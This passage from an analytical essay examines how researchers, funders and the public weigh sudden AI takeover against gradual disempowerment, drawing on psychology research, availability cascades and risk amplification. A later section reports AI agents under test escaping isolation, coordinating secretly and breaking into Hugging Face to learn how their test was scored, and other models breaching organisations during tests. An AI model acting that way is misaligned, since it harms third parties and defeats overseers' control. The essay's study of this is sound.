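The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction eliminates all future generations. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version in which the middle outcome was a catastrophe that killed 80% of people.

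Only 23% of their British participants agreed with Parfit. The figure rose to 50% when participants read a short instruction to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they read about a very long and happy future for the survivors. Americans answered similarly, with 19% agreeing at first and 67% after reading about the happy future. These percentages exclude people who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order.

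In another version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. This raised the share of British participants who agreed with Parfit to 47%. In the American sample the share was 29%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the future. A takeover story with many deaths might likewise draw readers' attention to the killing and away from the permanent loss of control, which is also part of gradual disempowerment.

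In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that people were about equally likely to imagine extinction as sudden or gradual, but most assumed a catastrophic event with great suffering. In one experiment, some participants first decided how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, then answered the same question about human extinction. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among participants who had not considered the city. But when asked to divide limited resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare and homelessness, the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

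Changing how important people think a scenario is may therefore not change how much they want to spend on it. But the participants were members of the public, and people who allocate research money for a living may follow their stated beliefs more closely.

None of these experiments compares a sudden AI catastrophe with a gradual one. A researcher could do this by adapting a question from Coleman and colleagues, who asked how bad extinction would be if it happened immediately or gradually. Participants would read that people permanently lose control to AI either within a month or over 50 years. Both versions would have the same number of deaths, because otherwise nobody could tell whether participants were reacting to the speed or to the number of deaths.

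### Slow losses that nobody notices

People can also fail to react to a slow loss because they don't notice it. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a **shifting baseline**, in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later decline from there. The stocks can shrink enormously over a century while each generation sees only a modest loss.

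Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) found this pattern among 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and recalled catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Some old fishers may have exaggerated, but few of the young ones knew that the large species had ever been common.

Baselines can shift within a few years as well as between generations. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) studied over two billion tweets from the United States and found that people commented less on unusual temperatures after experiencing them repeatedly. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come from the previous two to eight years. Their tweets still became more negative in extreme temperatures, so people were still uncomfortable even though they commented on the weather less.

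The same thing could happen with human influence. An official who joins a ministry in 2040, when AI systems already draft every policy, would regard that as normal. If the systems were also choosing between the drafts by 2050, the official would see one new step, while someone who remembered 2020 would see a complete change in who governs. The analogy is weak in one respect, because written records of elections, wages and laws will survive, whereas a fisher who never saw a large grouper has nothing to compare today's catch with.

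### Whether suddenness should count

The table below assesses both scenarios on the five scales that Carbone and colleagues used for dread. No one in their study rated these scenarios, so the entries are based on the scenarios' original descriptions.

| Source of dread | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Does it make one scenario worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people exposed | Everyone, within months | Everyone, over decades | Slightly, because the sudden loss comes earlier |
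| Fatal consequences | Possible but not necessary | Possible if people can't meet basic needs | Yes, if more people die |
| Lack of control | Hard to stop once it begins | Looks easy to stop at first | Yes, if it changes the chance of stopping the loss |
| Involuntary exposure | AI systems force it on people | People agree to many of the steps | Only if agreeing to the steps means accepting the result |
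| Terror | High | Low | No, apart from the distress itself |

Lack of control needs particular care because it is easy to count twice. Suppose a funder gives takeover a 10% probability after considering how hard it would be to stop. If the funder then gives takeover extra weight for being uncontrollable, the same fact has raised its priority twice.

The main argument for worrying more about sudden events also rests on control. Gradual harm leaves time to notice and correct mistakes, while sudden harm may not. In the 1980s, governments learned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer and agreed to phase them out before the damage became catastrophic, but nobody could respond that way to a completed AI takeover.

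### The chance to correct a gradual loss

Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose that an AI system attempts a takeover and that people miss the signs 40% of the time. They get only one chance, so they lose control in 40% of cases. Now suppose that gradual disempowerment has ten stages, and that people have a 20% chance of reversing the process at each stage. They lose only if they fail ten times in a row, and the probability of that is

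0.8¹⁰ = 0.11.

With these figures, a gradual process that has begun is much less dangerous than a takeover attempt, even though people are far more likely to miss any single chance to stop the gradual process.

The calculation assumes that people are as able to reverse the process at the tenth stage as at the first. Kulveit and colleagues deny this, because strikes, taxes and votes would lose their force as AI replaced people. Suppose instead that the chance of reversal halves at each stage, from 20% to 10%, then 5% and so on. The probability of losing control becomes

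0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … = 0.65.

| Stages passed | Chance that nobody has reversed the process, if each stage offers 20% | The same chance, if the 20% halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% |
| 3 | 51% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% |

In the last column, most of the opportunity to correct the process is gone after three stages. Adding ten or even a hundred more stages would leave the chance of loss at about 65%. A process that lasts for decades can therefore leave very little time to correct it.

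The result depends on how quickly the power to correct declines. If the chance of reversal falls by a fifth at each stage instead of by half, people lose control 39% of the time, about as often as in the sudden case. The chance might instead rise as the harm becomes more obvious and more people demand action. If it rises by five percentage points at each stage, from 20% to 65%, they lose control less than 1% of the time.

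Uncertainty about the chance of reversing the process also matters, even if that chance is the same at every stage. Suppose there is an even chance that people can reverse the process 40% of the time at each stage, and an even chance that they can never reverse it. The average chance of reversing it at the first stage is still 20%, but over ten stages they lose control about 50% of the time, because the same obstacle may block all ten opportunities.

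To reverse the process, people have to notice the loss, agree to act, and still have the power to do so. Suppose the probabilities of these at the first stage are 50%, 80% and 50%, which makes the chance of reversal 20%. If only the third probability halves at each later stage, the chance of reversal halves too, which gives the 65% chance of loss calculated above. If better measurements meant that people always noticed, the chance of reversal at the first stage would double to 40%, and the chance of loss would fall to 39%. Almost all of that gain would come from the first few stages, when people could still use what they had learned.

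A sudden takeover might also give people more than one chance to prevent it. A weak system could try too early and fail, which would warn everyone. In Christiano's scenario of a slow build-up followed by a sudden revolt, people would lose the power to resist long before the revolt began. The length of the final event is therefore a poor measure of how long people have to prevent it.

Someone who ranks takeover higher because gradual harm leaves time to correct it should examine whether people would keep the power to correct it. Researchers could already study part of this by recording how often organisations that have handed decisions to AI systems take them back after a serious mistake, and whether they still employ anyone who knows how to make those decisions. If a bank can return to human judgement after one year of using AI but not after five, the chance of reversal is falling, and the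 rate of the fall would be a better guide than the 20% and the halving assumed here.

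## Checking whether a community is repeating its own alarm

Researchers and forecasters also learn about risks from one another. If ten of them say AI is likely to seize power, a funder needs to know whether all ten worked through the evidence, or two did and the other eight relied on their judgment. The same question arises when ten people say the danger is exaggerated.

### How a cascade builds

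*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses the term **availability cascade** for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people repeat it, and people repeat it because it seems plausible. The cascade combines two processes, and people's motives for repeating the claim differ between them.

In an *informational* cascade, people want to know the truth and use other people's opinions as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of an abandoned waste dump. Ames appears to think it is dangerous. Barr had serious doubts but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have dismissed the idea but accepts it because two people already believe it. Douglas accepts it without further thought, and Entin joins in because he thinks his friends can't all be wrong. None of them is being foolish, since few people can test soil themselves and other people's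 opinions are often informative. A cascade like this requires people who have little reliable information of their own and who differ in how easily others persuade them.

In a *reputational* cascade, people say what they think will win approval. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern, to avoid looking "weak on the environment" if opinion turns. Kuran and Sunstein call this knowledge falsification, or publicly misstating what you believe about a risk. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people compared the lengths of lines. Participants often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing several of Asch's assistants give it, but far less often when one assistant disagreed.

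The two processes strengthen each other because listeners can't easily tell a sincere opinion from one voiced to fit in. If Ames exaggerates his worry to please his neighbours, Barr still treats it as evidence. People with doubts also stop voicing them, so the remaining doubters hear less agreement and begin to wonder whether they have missed something obvious.

Some people deliberately start or steer cascades by publicising selected incidents. Kuran and Sunstein call them **availability entrepreneurs**. For example, American journalists often wrongly report that suicides rise around Christmas, partly because suicide hotlines supply the stories at the time of year when people give most to charity. Kuran and Sunstein don't accuse the hotlines of cynicism, and they think the donations may save more lives than are lost because of the publicity. They also think many campaigners, perhaps most,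 believe their own warnings, partly because everyone they know believes them too.

### What ten matching opinions are worth

Economists began publishing mathematical models of informational cascades in 1992. In a simple version, a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each person privately examines some evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, then says "yes" or "no" in public. People speak in turn and hear the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. Anyone who is still undecided follows their own evidence.

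1. The first person says what their own evidence suggests.
2. The second person does the same. If their evidence agrees with the first answer, they repeat it. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so they are undecided and follow their own.
3. If the first two people both said yes, the third has two pieces of evidence for yes and at most one for no. The third person therefore says yes whatever their own evidence suggests.
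4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said yes in any case, so the third answer tells them nothing. They are in the same position as the third person was, and so is everyone after them.

Each independent piece of evidence for the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Two pieces give odds of (7/3)² = 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Ten give (7/3)¹⁰ = 4,784 to 1, or 99.98%.

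| How ten people came to say yes | Independent pieces of evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| All deferred to the first speaker | 1 | 70% |
| Everyone copied after two matching answers | 2 | 84% |
| Five examined evidence, and five copied without adding any | 5 | 98.6% |
| All ten examined evidence and reported it | 10 | 99.98% |

The group in the second row can easily go wrong even though everyone in it behaves sensibly. The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two people. Among groups that reach a consensus, 9 in 58, or about 16%, settle on the wrong answer. Adding a thousand more people would not help, because they would all copy the answer already given.

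In the model, ten people who reported their own evidence would all give the same answer less than 3% of the time, but with copying they would do so 58% of the time. Unanimity on a hard question is therefore a reason to suspect copying. This doesn't hold for an easy question, because if each person's evidence were right 99% of the time, ten independent people would all agree in 90% of cases.

A consensus built on copying is also fragile. Suppose someone publishes a new piece of evidence against the claim, as strong as one person's private evidence. In the copying group, the probability that the claim is true falls from 84% to 70%, and the next person whose own evidence points against it will now answer no. If the ten answers had been independent, the probability would have fallen only from 99.98% to 99.95%. A community whose views change sharply after every new essay may have been relying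 on very few sources.

Real researchers usually give reasons and numbers, which convey more than a yes or no. Their errors can still overlap if they use the same data. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, the average of their forecasts is worth about as much as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8. However many forecasters join them, it never exceeds 2.

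Deferring to a better forecaster can still make sense. A novice who is right 60% of the time does better by copying a forecaster who is right 80% of the time. Even the majority view of eleven independent novices would be right only about 75% of the time. But the majority view of 101 independent novices would be right about 98% of the time, and the group loses that advantage if they all copy the forecaster. Novices can avoid this by acting on the forecaster's view but reporting their own separately.

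### How institutions strengthen and weaken a warning

News about a hazard also reaches people through institutions that decide what to pass on. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, compared this to a radio signal passing through a series of transmitters, each able to strengthen or weaken it. Their "amplification stations" include the scientists who assess a risk, public agencies, campaign groups, the news media, and friends and colleagues. They thought a signal would grow if there was a lot of information, if experts disputed it, if the reports were dramatic and if the words carried strong associations.

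Events also differ in what people think they foretell. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider concern, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody understands the technology and worse will follow. Kasperson and colleagues call this **signal value**. The effects can also spread to people who had no part in the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by over 25%.

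The selection can begin with the scientists. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a pesticide called ethylene dibromide. People were worried about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Politicians and journalists then heard about the risk from food and water but not the risk from air. Something similar could happen in AI safety if funders pay mainly for tests of whether models can escape. Most new results would then concern escape, whatever the size of the other risks.

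Weakening a signal is called **attenuation**. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Kuran and Sunstein add collisions with deer, which killed 100 people in the United States in 1996 but got much less coverage than industrial waste dumps. Gradual disempowerment has most of the features that weaken a signal. Journalists have no single event to report, and a small fall in labour's share of income doesn't seem like a sign of anything worse.

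Small differences in how often people pass on a story can compound. Suppose a researcher, a campaign group, an editor and a reader each pass on 80% of the takeover stories they receive and 40% of the stories about slow decline. Then 41% of takeover stories get through all four stages (0.8⁴), compared with 2.6% of stories about slow decline (0.4⁴). Each person is twice as likely to pass on a takeover story, but such a story is 16 times as likely to reach the final audience.

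The evidence for the framework is mixed. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain and amplified the risk on the way. But Kasperson and colleagues also relied on the American study of newspapers and causes of death, which is weaker support now that Pachur has compared it with German and Swiss data. Researchers have also studied attenuation less than amplification, although they have long recognised that it is just as common. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a more recent review, found over 50 articles on the framework since 2003, most of them about amplification.

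### Objections to both ideas

The word "amplification" suggests that a signal has a correct level. The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the framework treats the experts' view as the real risk and everyone else's as a distortion of it. Kasperson and colleagues had denied this, writing that no risk is "true" or "distorted". But without an independent estimate of a risk, it is hard to tell whether a signal has become too strong. An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, raises the related question of whether the framework's claim is that coverage is out of proportion to the risk or that the risk itself has changed. Experts' estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from negligible to very high, so there is no agreed level to compare the alarm with.

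The word "cascade" is even easier to misuse. Kuran and Sunstein developed the idea mainly from three scares they thought were exaggerated: the chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, Alar, a chemical farmers sprayed on apples, and the crash of TWA Flight 800. In each case they needed separate evidence that the danger was small. A cascade explains how a belief spread, and true beliefs can spread the same way, as with the belief that smoking causes cancer, which almost everyone who holds it learned from other people.

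Kuran and Sunstein accept this. They list the struggle for black civil rights in the United States among the movements with striking cascades, and they think availability entrepreneurs can do a great service by drawing attention to a neglected problem. They also describe cascades that hide a danger. If people who warn about global warming are treated as fanatics, for instance, others who share their concern will keep quiet, and action will come later than it should.

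Other people who take up the idea can easily forget these concessions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, calls it the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years. His *Availability Cascades* opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with "an endless series of hobgoblins, most of them imaginary". A reader who remembered only that remark could dismiss any warning, including one that later proved correct. Optimism about AI could also be a cascade, since investors and engineers copy one another and have reputations to protect.

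A critic who calls alarm about takeover a cascade should therefore be able to say who copied whom, what those people knew independently, and whether they say something different in private. Doing so would show only that the consensus rests on less evidence than it appears to. In the copying model, the consensus is still right 84% of the time.

### Deference and dissent in AI safety

Nobody appears to have measured how far AI safety researchers defer to a few forecasters, but the conditions for a cascade are present. Evidence about future AI systems is scarce, few people have time to check a forecasting model, and many people in the field know one another.

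Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic caused public alarm in September 2026, is an example. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. He then joined a circle of "rationalists", an online community that prizes rigorous reasoning, while living at a house in London where future AI researchers came to parties. He had been on the British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of its six members, including Coxon, later worked for AI companies. Another of the three, Joe Benton, left Anthropic shortly before Coxon and gave a similar warning.

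Two people who have read the same book and moved in the same circles are only partly independent sources, though either could have found the book unconvincing. Coxon resisted some of the pressure around him. A friend argued that pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, might be dangerous and tried to persuade him to stop working on it, but he carried on. His case illustrates how shared reading and friendship can link people's opinions, but one case can't show how common this is.

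Forecasts can also seem more independent than they are. Suppose a forecaster extends a chart of AI progress and predicts superintelligence by 2030. A think tank cites the forecaster, and experts who have read both then answer a survey. If a journalist reports that all three sources point to 2030, the evidence is one chart plus an unknown amount of extra judgement. People who work together don't always reach identical views, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave different dates after writing *AI 2027*. But because they had worked on the same project, their agreement that the date is fairly near is weaker evidence than the same agreement between two strangers.

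Social pressure can lead people to understate their concern or to overstate it. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are. In a group that works on preventing takeover, someone who thinks takeover unlikely may overstate their concern for fear of seeming naive or losing a grant. The same person could do both, like the graduate student Kuran and Sunstein imagine, who plays down a chemical spill in front of sceptical advisers and then exaggerates it to reporters.

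In Field's survey, AI experts fell into two clusters. Two separate cascades could have produced this split, but so could two groups knowing different arguments, since most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. Researchers could separate pressure from honest disagreement by asking half of a community's members for anonymous estimates and the other half for estimates to be published under their names. Higher named estimates would suggest pressure to sound alarmed, and lower ones would suggest pressure to sound calm. Doing the same with estimates for gradual disempowerment would show whether people feel freer to dismiss one scenario than the other.

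### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

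The public alarm came on 8 September, 13 days after METR's report, when Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times describes his post as a match thrown on a pile of developments that had not captured the world's attention on their own.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it added |
|---|---|---|
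| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Evidence that agents can break into a real company during a test |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations in misconfigured tests | Evidence of a similar problem at a second company |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | Details of how the agents cooperated and what they were trying to do |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | His judgement, and his account of what colleagues believe |
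| 8–9 September | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supports him | His own estimate, and a remark about the speed of progress |
| 9–13 September | The reported views of Coxon's post rise from 115 million to 169 million | No new evidence about AI |

Anthropic's disclosure is partly independent of OpenAI's. The companies trained their models separately, but they use similar methods, and in both cases the models were taking hacking tests. The incidents therefore provide more evidence about how agents behave in such tests than about how they behave in ordinary use.

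### What the resignation added

Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the people building it believe this. His resignation is much better evidence for the second claim. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left before any of his shares in Anthropic vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up that money is a good sign that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that the race would force companies to do so later.

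Kasperson and colleagues had listed resignations "in conscience" among the events with high signal value. They suggested that people take such a resignation to mean that managers are hiding risks and can't be trusted. Coxon rejected this reading of his case. He denied being a whistleblower, saying he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

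Hubinger's reply is better evidence of what insiders think, because he still worked at the company. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models was low. He worried about a superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves, a process he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* stressed that the figure was his personal estimate, not an official one.

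The more the figure surprised a reader, the more it should change their mind. Someone who already knew that many alignment researchers gave estimates of 10% or more learned little from it, while someone who thought only outsiders held such views learned that a senior employee did too. Hubinger's remark about the pace of self-improvement might be more informative than his percentage, because it concerns something Anthropic can observe, but the company's own data would be better evidence.

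### What the repetition added

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, reports that Coxon's announcement got 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI. That doesn't make it 28 times as informative. According to Fortune (2026), several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) described Coxon as echoing concerns that others had raised inside and outside the industry.

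Details also changed as the story spread. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but paddo's summary gives his figure as over 10% "this decade", which leaves about four years. NDTV wrote that Coxon had left Anthropic after three years, but he told Axios he had been there for four months, and the three years were his combined time at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both errors make the story slightly more striking, but two are too few to show that mistakes usually go in that direction.

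The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects reports of harm or danger from AI. The OECD's entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) labels the resignation itself as an incident or hazard. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous would be counting a warning along with the events that prompted it.

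Some of the amplification was deliberate. Hindustan Times reports that Coxon decided to resign on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and that they quickly spread his message. Those people included researchers at non-profits that had long warned of catastrophe, and in Kuran and Sunstein's terms they were availability entrepreneurs. Critics of AI regulation called the resignation part of a coordinated plot, but spreading a message after someone has decided to speak is not evidence of one.

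Counting the same evidence repeatedly can greatly inflate a probability estimate. Suppose a reader gave sudden takeover a 10% chance before July, and thinks the break-in was twice as likely if AI is heading for takeover as if it isn't. The odds should rise from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 18%. If the reader then doubles the odds three more times, for Coxon's post, Hubinger's reply and a week of headlines, the probability reaches 64%. That would be justified only if each of the three contained new evidence as strong as the break-in.

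### Sceptics and changed minds

Some critics objected to the warning without directly disputing the danger. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what people should do. That is a fair criticism, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Coxon did mention one possible measure, a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

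Others questioned the prediction. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but doubted his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia profits from AI development, which is a reason to look for Huang's arguments rather than rely on his opinion. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That did not happen, so insiders' predictions about timing deserve some caution. But Newport found the replies from people still at Anthropic more shocking than the resignation.

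Clear examples of people changing their minds are harder to find, but Coxon is one. He had assumed governments would slow AI development if necessary, and he says models improved at mathematics much faster than he expected. The leaders of rival AI companies agreed within days that development should slow down, but not all of them had necessarily changed their minds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long presented his company as the one most concerned with safety, so when he said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, he may have changed only what he was willing to say in public.

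Kuran and Sunstein's theory allows for both possibilities. In an informational cascade, people who had no opinion adopt one from others. When a reputational barrier breaks, people state opinions they already held. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three Anthropic researchers went public on the same night. That fits a broken barrier better, as does Coxon's claim that his colleagues were already afraid. Many of the people who read about it may fit the cascade description. Anonymous surveys from before September would help settle this. If Anthropic's researchers were giving estimates above 10% at that time, the alarm revealed opinions they already held.

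### Which scenarios the break-in supports

An event is evidence for a scenario to the extent that it is more likely to happen if the scenario is on course than if it isn't. By that standard, the break-in supports some scenarios much more than others.

| Scenario | What the break-in supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Large groups of agents can cooperate in attacking real organisations | Whether agents would seek lasting power, and whether governments could stop them |
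| Deliberate misuse | AI agents have hacking abilities that criminals or states would want | Whether attackers could obtain such agents and direct them |
| Christiano's "whimper" | Agents may pursue a measurable score in ways nobody intended | Whether the same tendency would damage institutions over decades |
| Gradual disempowerment | Very little directly | Whether people will keep the power to take decisions back |

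The case for a takeover scenario depends partly on the agents' motive. If METR is right, they attacked Hugging Face to understand a test, which doesn't require ruling anyone. Still, a narrow aim led to a break-in, which fits the instrumental convergence thesis. The agents were being tested on hacking, though, so they were more likely to try it than agents given another task.

The break-in could also make a catastrophe less likely by warning people early. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes Coxon himself as saying that "warning shots" like this one had made agreements between American AI companies more viable, although he doubted that they would prevent a global race.

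The summer's events provided almost no evidence for gradual disempowerment and none against it. A funder who moved money from research on gradual disempowerment to agent security after July may have had a good reason, if the break-in showed that security work was more urgent or more useful than it had seemed. It would be a mistake to move the money because gradual disempowerment had produced no comparable event, since it would not be expected to produce one.

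### Questions to ask about a shared alarm

These questions apply equally to a community that is alarmed and to one that is confident there is no danger.

1. How many independent sources lie behind the number? Follow each citation back to whoever first produced the estimate, and count two estimates as one if the second only repeats the first. If they share data but add separate judgement, they count as something between one and two.

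2. What did each person know for themselves? An employee who has seen unpublished results may add evidence even when their conclusion is familiar. Ask what they saw, because the conclusion alone doesn't reveal it.

3. Did people change their estimates after an event or after someone else spoke? Write down the dates. If estimates of takeover rose in late July, the break-in is a plausible cause, whereas a rise that began on 9 September more likely came from Coxon's post and the reaction to it.

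4. Would these people have said the same thing if the evidence had been different? A campaigner who calls every new model dangerous provides little information by saying it again, and neither does an investor who calls every model safe.

5. What happens to members who disagree? Look for people who doubted the majority view in public and find out whether they kept their jobs, grants and invitations. Then compare anonymous estimates with named ones.

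6. Can the dissenters' best argument be found in the community's own reading? If members can't state it, they may never have weighed it. An outside reviewer can help here, provided that the reviewer hasn't relied on the same few sources.

7. What news would make this community worry about a slow scenario? For gradual disempowerment, it might be a fall of five percentage points in labour's share of income, or a government that could no longer run its tax system without AI. If nobody can name such a sign, or nobody is collecting the data, the lack of alarm says little about the risk.

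## Judging whether researchers and forecasters are at fault for a skewed focus

A researcher can estimate probabilities carefully, trace every claim to its source and still spend years on the wrong scenario. Suppose two researchers both give sudden takeover a 10% chance this century and gradual disempowerment a 15% chance, but one thinks about takeover every day and disempowerment once a year, while the other does the reverse. They would report the same probabilities in a survey but choose different projects, notice different news and recommend different grants.

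In *Attunement*, the philosopher Georgi Gardiner describes political polarisation of this kind, in which two groups hold the same beliefs with the same confidence and differ only in what they emphasise. She thinks it is hard to correct because patterns of attention are harder to notice and measure than beliefs. Checking the two researchers' beliefs against the evidence would not show which one balances their attention better. Even if one researcher's balance is badly wrong, they may have had no reasonable way of knowing.

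### The case for criticism

Some philosophers argue that a pattern of attention can be faulty even when every belief behind it is true. In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, Jessie Munton argues that someone can be prejudiced against a group just because certain information about it comes to mind too readily, even if that information is accurate and well founded. She describes such a person's salience structure as "unduly organised" around the group.

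The idea can be extended to risk. Suppose a researcher hears that a ministry has let an AI system decide who gets welfare benefits, and asks only whether the system could escape. The question is reasonable, and the researcher's beliefs about escape may all be correct. But if every piece of news leads them to the same question, they will miss what this one suggests about officials losing the ability to decide. Prejudice also wrongs the people it is about, but a scenario can't be wronged, so the comparison supports criticizing the researcher only as an inquirer.

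Emphasis can also mislead an audience when no sentence is false. *Salience Perspectives*, Ella Whiteley's thesis, gives the example of two newspaper articles that contain the same information under different headlines. *Order-Based Salience Patterns in Language* (Whiteley 2024) argues that even the order of two items matters. Restaurant customers spend more when the most expensive wine is listed first, because the others then look cheap. When a topic is familiar or controversial, people tend to notice the first item most and assume it is the most relevant. When the topic is unfamiliar or dull, the last item may stand out instead. A report that always puts takeover before gradual disempowerment could therefore make takeover seem more important to people who follow AI closely and less important to newcomers.

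Whiteley distinguishes two grounds for criticising choices of emphasis. The *instrumental* criticism is that the emphasis leads people to false or harmful beliefs. The *constitutive* criticism is that the emphasis is itself a form of bias, whatever it leads to. For AI scenarios, the instrumental criticism is easier to support, because a researcher can give two groups of readers the same report in different orders and compare their estimates. The constitutive criticism requires knowing the right emphasis, which people disagree about.

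Gardiner calls getting the balance right "proper attunement" and offers guidelines for it rather than a formula. It is usually appropriate to dwell on a risk to the extent that it is manageable, severe or probable. Takeover and gradual disempowerment would both be severe, so by these guidelines nobody deserves criticism just for dwelling on one of them. She also thinks the fault usually lies in a habit, so a single article on takeover doesn't show that its author is at fault, though ten years of considering nothing else might.

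Criticism makes sense only if people have some control over what they attend to. Saint-Croix (2024), in *The Epistemology of Attention*, argues that people have more control over attention than over belief. Someone who can't simply decide to believe that takeover is unlikely can still decide to read the best argument for that view. She adds that telling people to believe what their evidence supports is not enough, because they could do so while reading only sources they expect to agree with. A forecaster who reads only tests of dangerous AI abilities may hold beliefs that fit their evidence perfectly, even though they have plenty of evidence about escape and none about wages.

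On Saint-Croix's account, we judge a person's attention by asking how much evidence they already have, whether further thought is productive, and whether it aims at the truth. A researcher studying AI takeover who is still learning from each new experiment does well on all three. One who rereads familiar arguments and feels more worried each time without learning anything does badly on the second.

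### The case for following what stands out

In *The Rationality of Salience*, Sebastian Watzl argues that it is generally rational to attend to whatever stands out. One reason is that people can't compare everything they might think about before choosing what to think about, since the comparison would itself take attention. He says people are entitled to attend to what stands out unless they have a reason not to or something has distorted what stands out to them. In the same way, they may believe what they seem to see without first testing their eyes, even though optical illusions exist.

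He gives two further arguments. People experience a salient thing as a demand from their situation, and he thinks this demand has limited authority. He also thinks the mental system behind salience serves to direct attention to what most needs it, and does so fairly reliably. That last claim is more convincing for a sudden noise than for a century-long risk, because a person who misjudges a noise soon finds out.

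Watzl also holds that people can't change what is salient to them at will, any more than they can decide not to notice a pop-up window. Salience changes slowly, through repetition, and depends partly on what people have gained by noticing similar things before. If this applies to research, someone whose papers on AI takeover have won grants may keep noticing signs of it for years without having chosen to.

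His defence covers only attention, and he explicitly denies that it is always rational to believe that the most salient patterns are the most significant. A specific reason for distrust also weakens the entitlement. Knowing that psychologists have documented availability effects is probably too general a reason, just as knowing about optical illusions is no reason to doubt that there is a chair in the room. Someone who realises that takeover has seemed urgent to them only since they watched a film last night does have a specific enough reason. An action that is rational for the person who takes it can also still be morally wrong.

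In *The Ethics of Attention*, Watzl describes attention as the product of a passive force, salience, and an active one, which includes deliberation and choice. Salience may determine what a grant-maker thinks of first, but a budget takes months to prepare, which leaves plenty of time for deliberation. Watzl discusses an evaluator whose unconscious prejudice makes them notice the weak parts of one group's CVs and the strong parts of another's. He suggests that it doesn't matter how the evaluator corrects this, as long as all the relevant parts get proper attention. Similarly, a grant-maker who can't stop thinking of AI takeover first can still set aside a day for proposals about other risks.

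### A formal defence of thinking about extremes

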